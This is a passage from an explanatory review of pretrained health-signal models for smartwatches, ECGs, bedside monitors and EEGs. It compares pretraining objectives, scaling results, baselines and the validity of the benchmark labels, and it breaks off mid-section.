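The second objective is a form of contrastive learning and involves no reconstruction. Given a week of our patient's data, the model has to pick out another of her weeks from a collection that also includes other people's. The model turns each week into a list of numbers, and training makes lists from the same person more similar and lists from different people less similar.

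In a common version, the model scores how similar the first week is to each candidate. Suppose our patient's other week scores 4, and three strangers' weeks score 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The probability that the model assigns to the right answer is

e^4 / (e^4 + e^1.5 + e^1 + e^0.5) = 0.86

and the training error is −ln 0.86 = 0.15. If all four weeks had the same score, the probability would be 0.25 and the error 1.39. Real training uses far more than three strangers, so the model needs finer distinctions.

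Traits that stay the same from week to week, such as resting heart rate, gait and bedtime, help with this task. Many of them also reflect age, fitness and chronic disease, so the method can produce useful health predictions without any labels. In principle, it should be less suited to conditions that come and go, because detecting that our patient had flu in one of the two weeks doesn't help with the task.

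Apple used this objective for its pulse and electrocardiogram models, which it described in January 2024 in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*. Erturk and colleagues used it again for the behaviour model, which they trained on 15.1 million weeks of data from 161,855 people. They deleted some hours at random from each week so that the model couldn't rely on any single detail.

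The behaviour model was tested on 57 tasks, some about lasting facts, such as a history of smoking, and others about temporary states, such as pregnancy or the quality of a night's sleep. It beat a strong baseline overall and did especially well on tasks that depend on behaviour, including sleep, so the concern about temporary states seems not to be decisive. Combining its outputs with those of the pulse model gave better predictions than the pulse model alone on most tasks. That makes sense, since ten seconds of pulse wave can reveal something about the arteries but not how far a person walks in a week.

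### Which objective works better?

Whether masked reconstruction works seems to depend on the signal. Erturk and colleagues got poor results from it on their hourly data. They argue that it puts too much weight on measures that are always available. A watch records steps all day but estimates VO2 max only after certain workouts, so a model can achieve a low overall error while reconstructing VO2 max poorly, even though VO2 max may be a better indicator of a person's health.

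Thukral and colleagues at Samsung found the opposite for the pulse wave. They pretrained several models on 17 million segments from about 32,000 smartwatch users, then tested the models on 14 yes-or-no tasks, including high blood pressure, abnormal blood tests and sleep stages.

| Pretraining objective | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Matching (three methods) | 0.626 to 0.639 |
| Filling in the hidden pulse wave | 0.655 |
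| Filling in the pulse wave after splitting it into slow and fast components | 0.667 |

Reconstruction works better on pulse waves, possibly because they have no rare but important column like VO2 max. But the differences are small and some test sets were tiny. In the laboratory study of high blood pressure, the best model's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on which fifth of the data the researchers tested it on.

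Google has continued to train its models by reconstruction. Its first Large Sensor Model, LSM (2024), learned from 40 million hours of data from 165,090 people. Google Research's *Scaling wearable foundation models* reports that LSM was up to 38% better than traditional methods at filling in missing data. LSM-2 (2025) added the treatment of real gaps described above. A model that fills in data well won't necessarily predict disease well, and SensorFM provides the most thorough test so far of whether the two go together.

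### SensorFM's five million people

Narayanswamy and colleagues sampled ten weeks of data from each of five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users in more than 100 countries. They dropped days missing more than 80% of their values. They then trained models of four sizes on data from 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and five million people, which makes 16 combinations.

For the health predictions, the researchers used data from 13,985 other people in three American studies: 1,655 from a study of metabolic and heart health, 6,377 from a sleep study and 5,953 from a mental health study. They averaged the model's outputs for each person over all days, added a measure of how much those outputs varied, and compressed the result to 50 numbers. They then trained a linear probe for each of 35 tasks, of which 20 were yes-or-no questions and 15 were quantities such as age or blood fats.

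This is the average AUROC over the 20 yes-or-no tasks. Bold marks the combinations in which model and data grow together:

| People in pretraining | 140,000 parameters | 930,000 parameters | 7.3 million parameters | 111 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | **0.664** | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
| 50,000 | 0.663 | **0.681** | 0.712 | 0.692 |
| 500,000 | 0.663 | 0.681 | **0.710** | 0.746 |
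| 5 million | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.716 | **0.752** |

The smallest model did not improve when trained on data from a thousand times as many people. The largest model performed worst when trained on data from only 5,000 people, because it overfitted despite early stopping.

Along the bold diagonal, the gain grows with each step, from 0.017 to 0.029 to 0.042. The average correlation between predicted and true quantities also rises, from 0.39 to 0.61. Liu and McDuff conclude that there is no sign of saturation.

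The rest of the table complicates that conclusion, because each step along the diagonal increases both the number of people and the size of the model. For the largest model, going from 500,000 people to five million added only 0.006 to AUROC and 0.004 to the average correlation. With five million people, going from 7.3 million parameters to 111 million added 0.036 to AUROC and 0.053 to the average correlation. Nearly all of the gain from the last step therefore came from the larger model, although model size also grew 15-fold in that step while the number of people grew tenfold. A model with a billion parameters might make better use of the additional people's data, but Narayanswamy and colleagues did not train one.

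SensorFM's developers appear to have had data from more than enough people for a model of 111 million parameters, whereas the developers of the record model RAVEN ran short of patients.

### Two billion hours or a trillion minutes?

The paper gives the size of the largest dataset as both more than two billion hours and more than one trillion minutes. Liu and McDuff present these as the same amount, but two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes.

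The trillion minutes and the two billion hours probably count different things. The dataset contains 175 million day-long samples, or 252 billion minutes. Counting those minutes separately for each of the watch's five sensors gives 1.26 trillion. The paper doesn't define its trillion, so this explanation is a guess. The two billion hours seem to count each person's time once, at about 400 hours per person. This total is less than the 4.2 billion hours in 175 million full days, which is plausible because the samples can overlap and have many gaps.

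Datasets are better compared by total hours recorded across all participants, because adding sensors to a watch doesn't increase the time it covers. Google's SensorFM had 50 times as many hours as LSM. Apple's behaviour model had slightly more than SensorFM, at 2.5 billion hours, but at hourly rather than one-minute resolution. Apple has an average of 94 weeks of data per person, which shows more of how each person changes over time. Google has at most ten weeks per person but 31 times as many people, so its data covers more kinds of people. No study has varied the number of people and the length of recording separately.

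### How much does SensorFM add to age, sex and weight?

Narayanswamy and colleagues compared SensorFM with two simpler models. One used 680 engineered features, which are standard statistics computed from the same signals, such as the average, the spread and the strength of the daily rhythm. There were 20 statistics for each of 34 measures. SensorFM did better on 34 of 35 tasks, all except prediabetes.

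The other model used only age, sex, BMI and race, with no watch data. Comparing SensorFM with it is a harder test, because a doctor usually has that information already. The comparison leaves out four tasks that were themselves age or body measurements. SensorFM did better on 24 of the remaining 30 tasks according to the paper's text, though its results table lists 31 such tasks.

The average AUROCs show where the watch data helped most:

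| Outcome | Tasks | Age, sex, BMI and race | Engineered features | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and social circumstances | 6 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Mental health | 5 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Heart, lungs and metabolism | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Treatment for a sleep disorder | 1 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

SensorFM was best at predicting whether a person has a job (AUROC 0.91), followed by whether they smoke (0.87). The employment result isn't surprising, because a watch records when its wearer gets up and moves around, and it isn't very useful to a doctor, who can ask the patient. The advantage for mental health is more interesting because people often don't report depression, and age and sex predict it poorly.

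For heart, lung and metabolic conditions, SensorFM, trained on data from five million people, scored on average about 0.02 higher than a model given only four facts from a form. The clearest improvement was for diagnosed diabetes, where SensorFM scored 0.763 and the four-fact model scored 0.688. SensorFM also scored higher for insulin resistance (0.761 versus 0.717) and high blood pressure (0.786 versus 0.762). The four-fact model did better for prediabetes and for high cholesterol or other blood fats.

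SensorFM can also estimate those facts from the signals. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with age and 0.81 with BMI, so part of its success at predicting disease may come from identifying older and heavier people. To test what else it contributes, the researchers gave the probe both SensorFM's outputs and the four facts. The combination beat the four facts alone on 25 of 31 tasks, so the watch data does add information beyond them. It did worse on five tasks, including prediabetes and diagnosed heart disease. With few labelled people, 50 additional inputs can add more noise than information.

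This also limits SensorFM's label efficiency. With very few labels, the four facts were the best predictors for many tasks, and SensorFM outperformed them only as the number of labelled people grew. SensorFM consistently outperformed the engineered features.

### Missing baselines

The engineered features might have done better with a different classifier. Narayanswamy and colleagues compressed all 680 of them to 50 numbers, as they did with SensorFM's outputs, and fitted a linear model. The compression keeps whatever varies most between people, even if it is unrelated to disease. Gradient-boosted trees could have used the original features directly. In the Columbia benchmark of health-record models, better features and a careful choice of classifier removed more than half of the best model's lead.

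A few familiar measures may provide much of the predictive value of wearable data. In *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers*, Esmaeilpour, Heydari and colleagues (2026) analysed 819 people from the study that supplied SensorFM's metabolic tasks. The most important wearable predictors of poor heart and metabolic health were step count, minutes of brisk activity and resting heart rate. A simple model using those three measures plus age, sex and BMI would have been an informative comparison for SensorFM.

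To improve SensorFM's predictions, the researchers had AI agents write and test more than 30,000 programs that turn the model's outputs into predictions. The best programs beat the linear probe on 16 of 20 yes-or-no tasks and 12 of 15 tasks that involve predicting a quantity. The researchers don't report a similar search for the engineered features, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement is due to SensorFM.

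The comparison also lacks a deep network trained only on the labelled people's minute-by-minute signals. SensorFM differs from the engineered features both in processing the full signal and in having learned from five million people, and a supervised network would separate the effects of these two differences. It would probably do badly on insulin resistance, for which only 779 people had labels, but its performance is harder to predict for diagnosed depression or anxiety, for which 10,615 people had labels. When Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test on health records, a transformer without pretraining achieved more than half of the pretrained version's lead over boosted trees.

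### What do the 35 labels measure?

Only six of the 35 tasks have labels from laboratory tests, while 21 use what participants reported about themselves, including their diagnoses, and eight use questionnaires about mood, stress or sleep. A person with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy in the task on diagnosed diabetes. Someone who knows she has high blood pressure may take a drug that slows her heart, so the model could be detecting the treatment rather than the disease.

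Three tasks involve predicting a person's score on a standard formula for heart disease risk. These formulas use age and sex as inputs, so knowing a person's age already helps predict the score. The four basic facts gave better predictions than SensorFM on all three tasks. When the AI agents had both SensorFM's outputs and the four facts, the correlation for one of the scores rose from 0.78 to 0.90, perhaps because their programs came closer to reproducing the formula. These tasks do not measure how well a model predicts who will have a heart attack.

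The 35 tasks also overlap. Depression, for example, appears both as a questionnaire score and as a yes-or-no question about whether that score is at least 10. The same is true of anxiety, stress, blood sugar and insulin resistance, so ten of the tasks cover only five outcomes. Winning on 34 of the 35 tasks is therefore less impressive than it would be if each task covered a different outcome.

The tasks concern conditions that people already had, or scores that the researchers could calculate at the time, so none of them tests whether SensorFM can predict a future illness. Most of the health-record models in earlier sections were tested on the harder problem of forecasting new events. Narayanswamy and colleagues themselves call for tests against diagnoses in health records.

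### Pretraining on records and wearables together

A watch could fill the long gaps in a health record. Our patient's record is empty between March and November, but her watch might have shown her resting heart rate rising in the weeks before her chest pain. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data*, propose a model that learns from both sources at once. (They are a different team from the one that studied scaling on MIMIC.)

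The model learns to fill in hidden codes and signals, as other models do, but it also has two tasks that connect the health record to the wearable data. It predicts the next code in the record from the wearable data that precedes it, and it uses the record to predict heart rate and activity after each medical event. For our patient, the code prediction task would reward the model for linking a rising heart rate in early November to the chest pain code on the 19th.

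Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs for predicting diagnoses and hospital stays a year ahead:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best record model alone | 0.716 |
| Separate record and wearable models, outputs combined | 0.731 |
| Joint model without the two connecting tasks | 0.728 |
| Joint model | 0.756 |

On these figures, pretraining on both sources helps only if the model also learns to predict one from the other.

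But the figures aren't reliable enough to support that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report using UK Biobank data with a median of 182 days of wear per person, including heart rate from a pulse sensor. According to *Wearable accelerometer-derived physical activity and incident disease*, UK Biobank's wearable study asked people to wear a movement sensor for one week. Zhang and colleagues also put the computing time at 3.1 million GPU-hours and, in the same sentence, call that number a placeholder for readers to replace. Unless they can explain where six months of pulse data came from, we can't conclude much about joint pretraining from their experiment. Apple's Heart and Movement Study would be a better place to test the idea, since it has up to five years of watch data and also collects medical records.

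## Do ECG, EEG and bedside monitor models improve with size?

Larger ECG and bedside monitor models usually predict better when researchers vary only the size, but the choice of network, the training method and the number of labelled patients often matter more. In a comparison of eight pretrained ECG models, the smallest did best overall, and the larger version of an EEG model often does worse than the smaller one.

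### The smallest of eight ECG models

A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity for ten seconds from 12 angles, called leads. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) tested eight pretrained models on 26 tasks from 12 public datasets. The tasks fall into seven categories: reading adults' ECGs, reading children's ECGs, findings that normally require an ultrasound scan of the heart, heart diagnoses at discharge, other diagnoses at discharge, acute care, and patient characteristics such as age and sex.

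The main supervised baseline was S4, a state-space model. This type of network processes a recording in order and updates a running summary with each new reading. S4 has just 2.2 million parameters and learned only from each task's labelled ECGs.

These are the AUROCs of S4 and five of the pretrained models after fine-tuning:

| Model | Parameters | ECGs in pretraining | Reading adults' ECGs (PTB-XL dataset) | Ultrasound findings | Heart diagnoses | Death | Sex |
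|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-CPC | 3.8 million | 10.7 million | 0.949 | 0.831 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.933 |
| S4 | 2.2 million | None | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.919 |
| ECGFounder | 33.8 million | 10.7 million | 0.934 | 0.817 | 0.768 | 0.810 | 0.913 |
| ECG-JEPA | 87.2 million | 174,000 | 0.940 | 0.817 | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.904 |
| ECG-FM | 93.9 million | 1.5 million | 0.927 | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.811 | 0.919 |
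| HuBERT-ECG | 97.2 million | 9.1 million | 0.915 | 0.792 | 0.719 | 0.722 | 0.810 |

ECG-CPC, the Oldenburg team's own model, is a state-space model trained to pick out the true continuation of a recording from a set of false ones. Pretraining took three weeks on a single GPU. ECG-CPC led or shared the lead in five of the seven categories. ECG-JEPA was best at reading children's ECGs, while ECG-CPC, ECG-JEPA and ECGFounder were about equally good at reading adults' ECGs.

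Pretraining looks less useful when the models are compared with S4, the supervised baseline. Al-Masud and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ECG-CPC and S4 on heart diagnoses or acute care. HuBERT-ECG, which is 44 times as large as S4 and was pretrained on 9.1 million ECGs, ranked below S4 in all seven categories. So did ECGFM-KED, a smaller pretrained model.

ECGFounder shows how a weak network can hide the benefit of pretraining. It uses a convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, and its developers trained it on diagnostic labels rather than unlabelled signals. When Al-Masud and colleagues compared it with the same network trained from scratch on each task, pretraining raised AUROC from 0.803 to 0.817 for ultrasound findings and from 0.744 to 0.810 for death. These gains only brought the network to roughly the level that S4 reached without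 pretraining.

The results also depend on how researchers fine-tune a model. The Oldenburg team set the learning rate for the early layers up to 100 times lower than for the final classifier. When they used the same rate throughout, ECG-FM and HuBERT-ECG scored about 0.50 on all three datasets they checked, no better than guessing, while ECG-CPC lost at most 0.023. A team that used only a single rate could easily conclude that the large models had learned nothing.

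Keeping the pretrained weights fixed is simpler, but the models then lost most of their advantage, and S4 ranked first or joint first in every category. A hospital with plenty of labelled ECGs would therefore do about as well by training S4 itself as by fitting a classifier to the outputs of any of these models.

### How many labelled ECGs does pretraining save?

Pretraining should help more when labels are scarce. To test this, Al-Masud and colleagues trained S4 and three pretrained models on smaller and smaller parts of EchoNext, a dataset that pairs ECGs with ultrasound findings. They fitted a curve to each model's error and used the curves to work out how many ECGs each pretrained model would need to match S4:

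| ECGs used to train S4 | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC | ECGFounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 27 | 53 | 75 |
| 500 | 85 | 135 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 340 | 510 |
| 2,000 | 800 | 800 | 1,240 |

The pretrained models need 3.3 to 9 times fewer labelled ECGs in the first row of the table, but only 1.6 to 2.5 times fewer in the last row. The ninefold reduction is the least certain of these figures because the first row extends the curves well below the smallest training set the researchers tested, which was 1/128 of the data, or around 600 ECGs. The last row lies within the range they tested.

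AUROC rises fairly slowly as labels are added, so a model that needs far fewer labels may be only slightly more accurate. With 1,000 labelled ECGs, the fitted AUROC is about 0.77 for ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC and 0.75 for S4. Even for this one task, the best model depends on the number of labels, with ECG-JEPA ahead below about 1,000 ECGs and ECG-CPC ahead above that.

### Separating the network from the training method

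ECG-CPC differs from its larger rivals in network, training method and often data, so we can't tell from the benchmark which of these made the difference. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. The Uppsala-led team pretrained more than 120 models, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on up to 90% of a dataset of 2.3 million ECGs.

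They trained two kinds of network, a transformer and a convolutional network called a ResNet, each with and without labels. The labels covered six common problems with the heart's rhythm or electrical conduction. Without labels, the ResNets learned to match neighbouring stretches of the same patient's ECG, and the transformers learned to fill in hidden heartbeats. They then fitted linear probes for 11 sets of outcomes in other datasets.

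The next table shows the loss on two of these tests, where lower is better. The first covers nine ECG classes, such as atrial fibrillation, that resemble the pretraining labels. The second is predicting the patient's sex, which those labels don't cover.

| Network and pretraining | ECG classes: under 100,000 parameters | ECG classes: at least 100 million | Sex: under 100,000 parameters | Sex: at least 100 million |
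|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, with labels | 0.182 | 0.131 | 0.632 | 0.577 |
| ResNet, without labels | 0.285 | 0.172 | 0.597 | 0.516 |
| Transformer, with labels | 0.303 | 0.234 | 0.664 | 0.561 |
| Transformer, without labels | 0.292 | 0.207 | 0.637 | 0.501 |

Every row improves with size. But on the ECG classes, the smallest ResNets trained with labels did better than transformers more than 1,000 times as large. Someone who compared only those models would wrongly conclude that size makes predictions worse. The large transformer trained without labels was the best model at predicting the patient's sex.

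Comparisons of published models mix up these effects in the same way. ECGFounder is a convolutional network trained with labels on more than 10 million ECGs, while ECG-FM is a transformer three times as large, trained without labels on 1.5 million. Plotting their scores against their sizes therefore can't isolate the effect of size. The MERL ResNet and transformer are easier to compare because they were pretrained with the same method on the same 800,000 ECGs. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned both, the ResNet's average AUROC was 0.848 with 3.9 million parameters, and the transformer's was 0.805 with 5.5 million.

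### Does more ECG data carry over to new tasks?

On held-out patients from the pretraining dataset, the models trained with labels stopped improving at about a million parameters. More ECGs still helped, so these models were limited by data rather than size. The models trained without labels kept improving with both size and data, because there is more to learn about the shape of a heartbeat than is needed to predict six diagnoses.

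On the other datasets, Li and colleagues measured how fast the loss fell, using the same kind of scaling formula as the record-model studies. ResNets gained more than transformers from extra parameters. They estimated that a transformer would need 19 times as many parameters to match what a ResNet gains from ten times as many when both train with labels, and 288 times as many when both train without them.

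However, the second figure doesn't isolate the effect of network type. The ResNets and transformers pretrained without labels also had different pretraining tasks, so part of the gap may come from matching recordings rather than filling in missing parts of them.

Training without labels made better use of additional ECGs. The team describes it as up to 16 times more data-efficient, but that figure is a ratio of two exponents and doesn't mean it needs a sixteenth of the data. The exponents describe how quickly the loss falls as ECGs are added. For the transformers on EchoNext, they were 0.366 without labels and 0.004 with labels. Ten times as many ECGs would therefore cut the reducible part of the loss by 57% without labels (10^−0.366 = 0.43) and by about 1% with them.

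Even so, the total improvement was modest. On EchoNext, the loss of the transformers trained without labels fell from 0.239 with fewer than 100 pretraining ECGs to 0.218 with more than a million. Most of the loss is either unavoidable or cannot be removed with a linear probe.

Improvements on the pretraining task also transferred better when models were pretrained without labels. Halving the reducible part of a transformer's pretraining loss would cut its reducible loss on EchoNext by 21% without labels but by only 3% with them. This fits the Oldenburg results, in which ECGFounder was strong at reading adults' ECGs, the task closest to its training labels, and weaker on discharge diagnoses. Adding more labels does not reliably fix this. When the Uppsala team increased the number of pretraining diagnoses from 9 to 927, predictions improved on the same dataset, but the effect on other datasets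 depended heavily on which diagnoses they had added.

No single scaling rule works for all ECG models. Li and colleagues' fits for the nine ECG classes imply that, given ten times as much computation, a transformer should be 1.3 times as large if it trains with labels and 5.4 times as large if it trains without them.

The study is less informative about whether pretraining beats supervised training. Fine-tuned ECG-FM had the highest average AUROC, 0.882, compared with 0.812 for the best network trained from scratch. But the 14 networks in that second group did not include S4 or any other state-space model. None of them scored above 0.823 when predicting sex, while S4 scored 0.919 in the Oldenburg team's tests. The two teams split the data differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger baseline would have removed much of ECG-FM's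 lead.

The two teams even rank the same published models differently. On EchoNext, the Oldenburg team reported 0.817 for ECGFounder and 0.772 for ECG-FM, while the Uppsala team reported 0.793 for ECGFounder and 0.819 for ECG-FM. The teams used different learning rates and may have tested the models on different sets of ultrasound findings. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between models in either study.

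### Aether's scaling law for bedside monitors

Monitors in intensive care record the ECG, blood pressure, pulse wave and breathing continuously, often for days. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, used such recordings to train Aether, a family of more than 100 models with 20 million to 2.1 billion parameters. (They are a different team from the one in Uppsala.)

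Aether takes in one hour of signals at a time, cut into 18,000 pieces of a fifth of a second each. Pretraining hides 30% of the pieces, and the model fills them in. The researchers then fitted linear probes for eight tasks. Four cover the start of drugs to raise blood pressure, a move to a ventilator, either of these events, and death in hospital. The other four cover sepsis, kidney injury, the response of blood pressure to fluids, and readiness to come off a ventilator.

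Most scaling laws predict the pretraining loss. Aether's law directly predicts the average ranking error on the eight tasks, which is 1 − AUROC, and it includes the number of labelled patients:

error = 1/(2 + *P*^*g*/(*A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*))

*P* is the number of labelled patients per task, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of hours in pretraining. The fitted constants are *A* = 6,931.568, *B* = 19.421, *a* = 0.513, *b* = 0.050 and *g* = 0.296. With no labelled patients, the fraction in the denominator is zero and the error is 1/2, the same as guessing. Adding patients, parameters or hours makes the fraction larger and the error smaller.

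Take a model with 720 million parameters and 5,000 labelled patients, slightly more than the tasks offer on average. *P*^*g* is then 5,000^0.296 = 12.44. The table compares two lengths of pretraining:

| | 120,000 hours | 36.3 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Model size term, *A*/*N*^*a* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Data term, *B*/*D*^*b* | 10.82 | 8.13 |
| Sum of the two terms | 11.02 | 8.33 |
| 12.44 divided by the sum | 1.13 | 1.49 |
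| Predicted error | 0.320 | 0.286 |
| Predicted AUROC | 0.680 | 0.714 |

Pretraining for 300 times as long therefore raises AUROC by about 0.03. Doubling the number of labelled patients to 10,000, with only the short pretraining, would achieve almost three-quarters of that gain, lowering the error to 0.295. For a hospital that can easily label more patients, labelling is a better use of effort than longer pretraining.

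The same results make a stronger case for pretraining where labels are expensive. The team calculates that a 720-million-parameter model needs 4,986 labelled patients to reach an error of 0.32 after the short pretraining, but only 1,949 (61% fewer) after the long pretraining.

The table also shows that a larger model would now gain little. The size term is already much smaller than the data term. With 36.3 million hours of data, the law predicts an error of 0.301 for 20 million parameters, 0.286 for 720 million, 0.285 for 2.1 billion and 0.283 for an infinitely large model.

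Li and colleagues emphasise that larger models need less data. In their example, a model with 50 million parameters can match one with 25 million trained on 4.8 million hours of data, while using 52% fewer hours. Under the same scaling law, this saving shrinks quickly as models grow, and doubling a model of 720 million parameters would save only about 12%. With ten times as much computation, they recommend a model only 1.2 times as large, trained on 8.2 times as many hours of data.

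The wearable model SensorFM showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had data from millions of people rather than from a single hospital.

### What are the 36.3 million hours?

The dataset contains only 398,204 hours of distinct recordings, so 36.3 million hours requires about 91 passes through them. Under the scaling law, each repeated pass counts as new data. That may work for small models, but larger ones can overfit, as RAVEN's did.

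The team reports a run of 36.3 million hours only for the model with 20 million parameters, and its figures for a 720-million-parameter model at that length come from the formula. The distinct recordings supply about 360 tokens per parameter for the small model but only ten for the larger one, so the small model's success is weak evidence that the larger one would succeed.

At the low end of the range, 120,000 hours is very little training. Each update uses a batch of 512 one-hour inputs, so the model receives only about 230 updates. The learning rate gradually rises over 100 of them and falls over another 100. Much of the gain from longer pretraining may therefore come from finishing the training rather than from having more data.

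Li and colleagues tested the law on results they hadn't used to fit it. Its predictions of the 2.1-billion-parameter model's error were off by 0.009 on average. That is a good result for predicting the error itself, but it is not small compared with the effect of pretraining. When the team extended this model's pretraining from 119,000 to 1.6 million hours, the measured error fell by 0.033 to 0.043, depending on the number of labelled patients. The law implies a fall of only 0.011 to 0.015, probably because it underestimates how badly such a large model does after 230 updates.

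The pretraining and test recordings both come from MIMIC-III, which covers a single hospital. No patient appears in both sets, but the monitors, staff and treatment habits were the same.

At 720 million parameters, pretraining raised average AUROC by 0.064 over the same network with random weights. The pretrained model also beat 13 published models on all eight tasks, with an average error 0.036 lower than the best of them. These baselines are the study's weakest part, because they were built for general forecasting or wearable signals and none is a specialised ECG model such as ECG-FM.

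More importantly, the comparison has no supervised baseline. Li and colleagues did not train a network such as S4 from scratch on the labelled patients, or gradient-boosted trees on simple summaries such as average heart rate and lowest blood pressure. They also didn't use age, laboratory results or any other part of the health record. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann found that logistic regression on simple inputs like these can predict well in intensive care. Aether's results show that pretraining is better than random weights, but they don't show that a hospital should prefer a pretrained model to a simple one.

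### Two benchmarks of EEG models

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use it to diagnose epilepsy and study sleep. Researchers use it for brain–computer interfaces, which let people control a device by, for example, imagining moving a hand.

Two recent benchmarks give different impressions of pretrained EEG models. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 13 datasets and found that specialist models trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 pretrained models with 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks in its EEG-Arena benchmark, and the pretrained models did better on most tasks.

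Part of the disagreement probably comes from the amount of labelled data. Liu and colleagues tested models in two settings. In one, the models trained on labelled recordings from several people and were tested on someone new. In the other, they had only a small sample from the person being tested, 1% to 5% as much data as in the first setting.

EEG-Arena's results suggest that pretraining helps least when labelled data is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained each of ten models twice, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. Pretraining raised the average score by 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labelled data and by 8.2 points with all of it. All ten models benefited from pretraining when they had at least 25% of the labelled data.

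This is the opposite of what developers hoped for and what the Oldenburg team found with ECGs. Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model general patterns, which it can only connect to a particular task with enough labelled examples. Another possibility is that neither version learns much from 2% of the labels, so their results differ little. In either case, pretraining may not make up for a shortage of labelled EEGs.

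Results also depend on how a foundation model is adapted. Liu and colleagues found that linear probes were often inadequate, so comparisons that use them will favour specialist models. EEG-Arena's paired comparison used fine-tuning.

The tasks also differ. Liu and colleagues concentrate on brain–computer interfaces, including some that detect the brain's response to flickering lights. EEG-Arena covers these interfaces too, but also has many tasks on sleep, clinical diagnosis and emotion. Its 57 tasks come from 23 datasets, so the tasks are not independent, and a dataset that suits pretrained models can count several times.

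Baselines vary even more across the field. Chen and colleagues list 11 earlier EEG benchmarks, three of which included no supervised deep learning model. EEG-Arena has far more baselines, but it summarises the results mainly by average rank, which gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. The ranks also cover different tasks for different models, because many models accept only certain electrode arrangements. Several of the EEG-Arena researchers also developed HEAR, a pretrained model that ranked highly, although another team's model, REVE, ranked first in the setting where HEAR did well.

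### More EEG data or larger EEG models?

Larger EEG models were not reliably better in either benchmark. In EEG-Arena, the base version of REVE, with 69 million parameters, outperformed the large version, with 408 million. The small version of another model, ST-EEGFormer, also outperformed its larger versions.

More pretraining data did help. Chen and colleagues pretrained REVE-base six times, on 600 to 30,000 hours of EEG, with the same network and training method. From the smallest amount of data to the largest, the average score after fine-tuning rose by 6.7 percentage points when the training and test recordings came from the same people, and by 4.2 points when they came from different people. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital using the model on new patients. Fine-tuning also changed the weights less in models pretrained on more data, which suggests that they started closer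 to a good solution.

No experiment has tested the effect of size in EEG models as carefully as the Uppsala team did for ECG. The models in EEG-Arena differ in their networks, data and training methods, as the published ECG models did. Comparing those ECG models had hidden gains from size, which the Uppsala team found by separating these factors. Similar gains could be hidden in the EEG comparison.

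Large EEG models may also have too little training data. REVE's developers trained it on 61,415 hours of recordings, one of the larger collections in Liu and colleagues' survey of 55 models but a tiny fraction of the amount used for SensorFM. SensorFM's largest version outperformed the smaller ones only when trained on plenty of data. Testing whether EEG models behave the same way would require training every size of REVE on several amounts of data.

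## Do signal models work on other devices and other patients?

Signal models often work at new hospitals and on new devices, but usually only after researchers train a new classifier on labelled recordings from the new setting. Even then, the benefit of pretraining can shrink. In a health system outside its training data, SleepFM, a model of overnight sleep recordings, lost more than half of its lead over a simple model, although a newer version kept its lead. There is much less evidence for smartwatches, and no published test seems to exist of Google's SensorFM or Apple's behaviour model on another company's watch.

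### What changes between settings?

If our invented patient replaces her smartwatch, her recordings may look quite different even though her heart hasn't changed. Some watches take 250 readings of the pulse wave a second and others take 50. At 75 beats a minute, each heartbeat lasts 0.8 seconds, which is 200 readings on the first kind of watch and 40 on the second. To a model trained on the faster recordings, 40 readings would look like a beat of 0.16 seconds, or 375 beats a minute. Researchers therefore convert recordings to the model's sampling rate first, but this can't restore detail the slower sensor missed.

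The position of the sensor matters too. Hospitals usually clip a pulse sensor to the finger of a patient who is lying still, while a watch sits on a moving wrist. Movement, a loose strap and daylight all distort the signal. Darker skin absorbs more of the sensor's light, which can also distort it. The pulse studies below don't compare the models' accuracy across skin tones.

Manufacturers also process the data differently. Apple's behaviour model, for example, relies on estimates of VO2 max, and another company's watch might give a different estimate for the same person.

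Finally, the people being recorded also differ. Patients in a sleep laboratory are there because a doctor suspects a disorder, and hospital ECGs come disproportionately from people who are ill. People who buy a smartwatch are probably healthier than either group.

### Everyday recordings or clean ones?

Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse-PPG*, tested whether a pulse model learns more from noisy everyday recordings or from clean hospital ones. They pretrained one version on recordings from 120 Americans who wore a smartwatch during the day for up to 100 days, without removing the noise, and another on clean recordings from 18,210 hospital patients in MIMIC-III. They then fitted linear probes for 11 tasks from five datasets.

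The everyday version did better on 10 of the 11 tasks, including predicting blood pressure from finger sensors. The exception was sleep disturbance, probably because the participants wore their watches only while awake.

The everyday data may have led to better results partly because there was more of it. The everyday training set held about 40,000 hours, compared with 12,600 hours of hospital recordings, though it came from only 84 people. The benefit also depended on the training method. When Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaPaGei, an existing pulse model, everyday data did better on only six of the 11 tasks.

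The setting of the test made a much larger difference:

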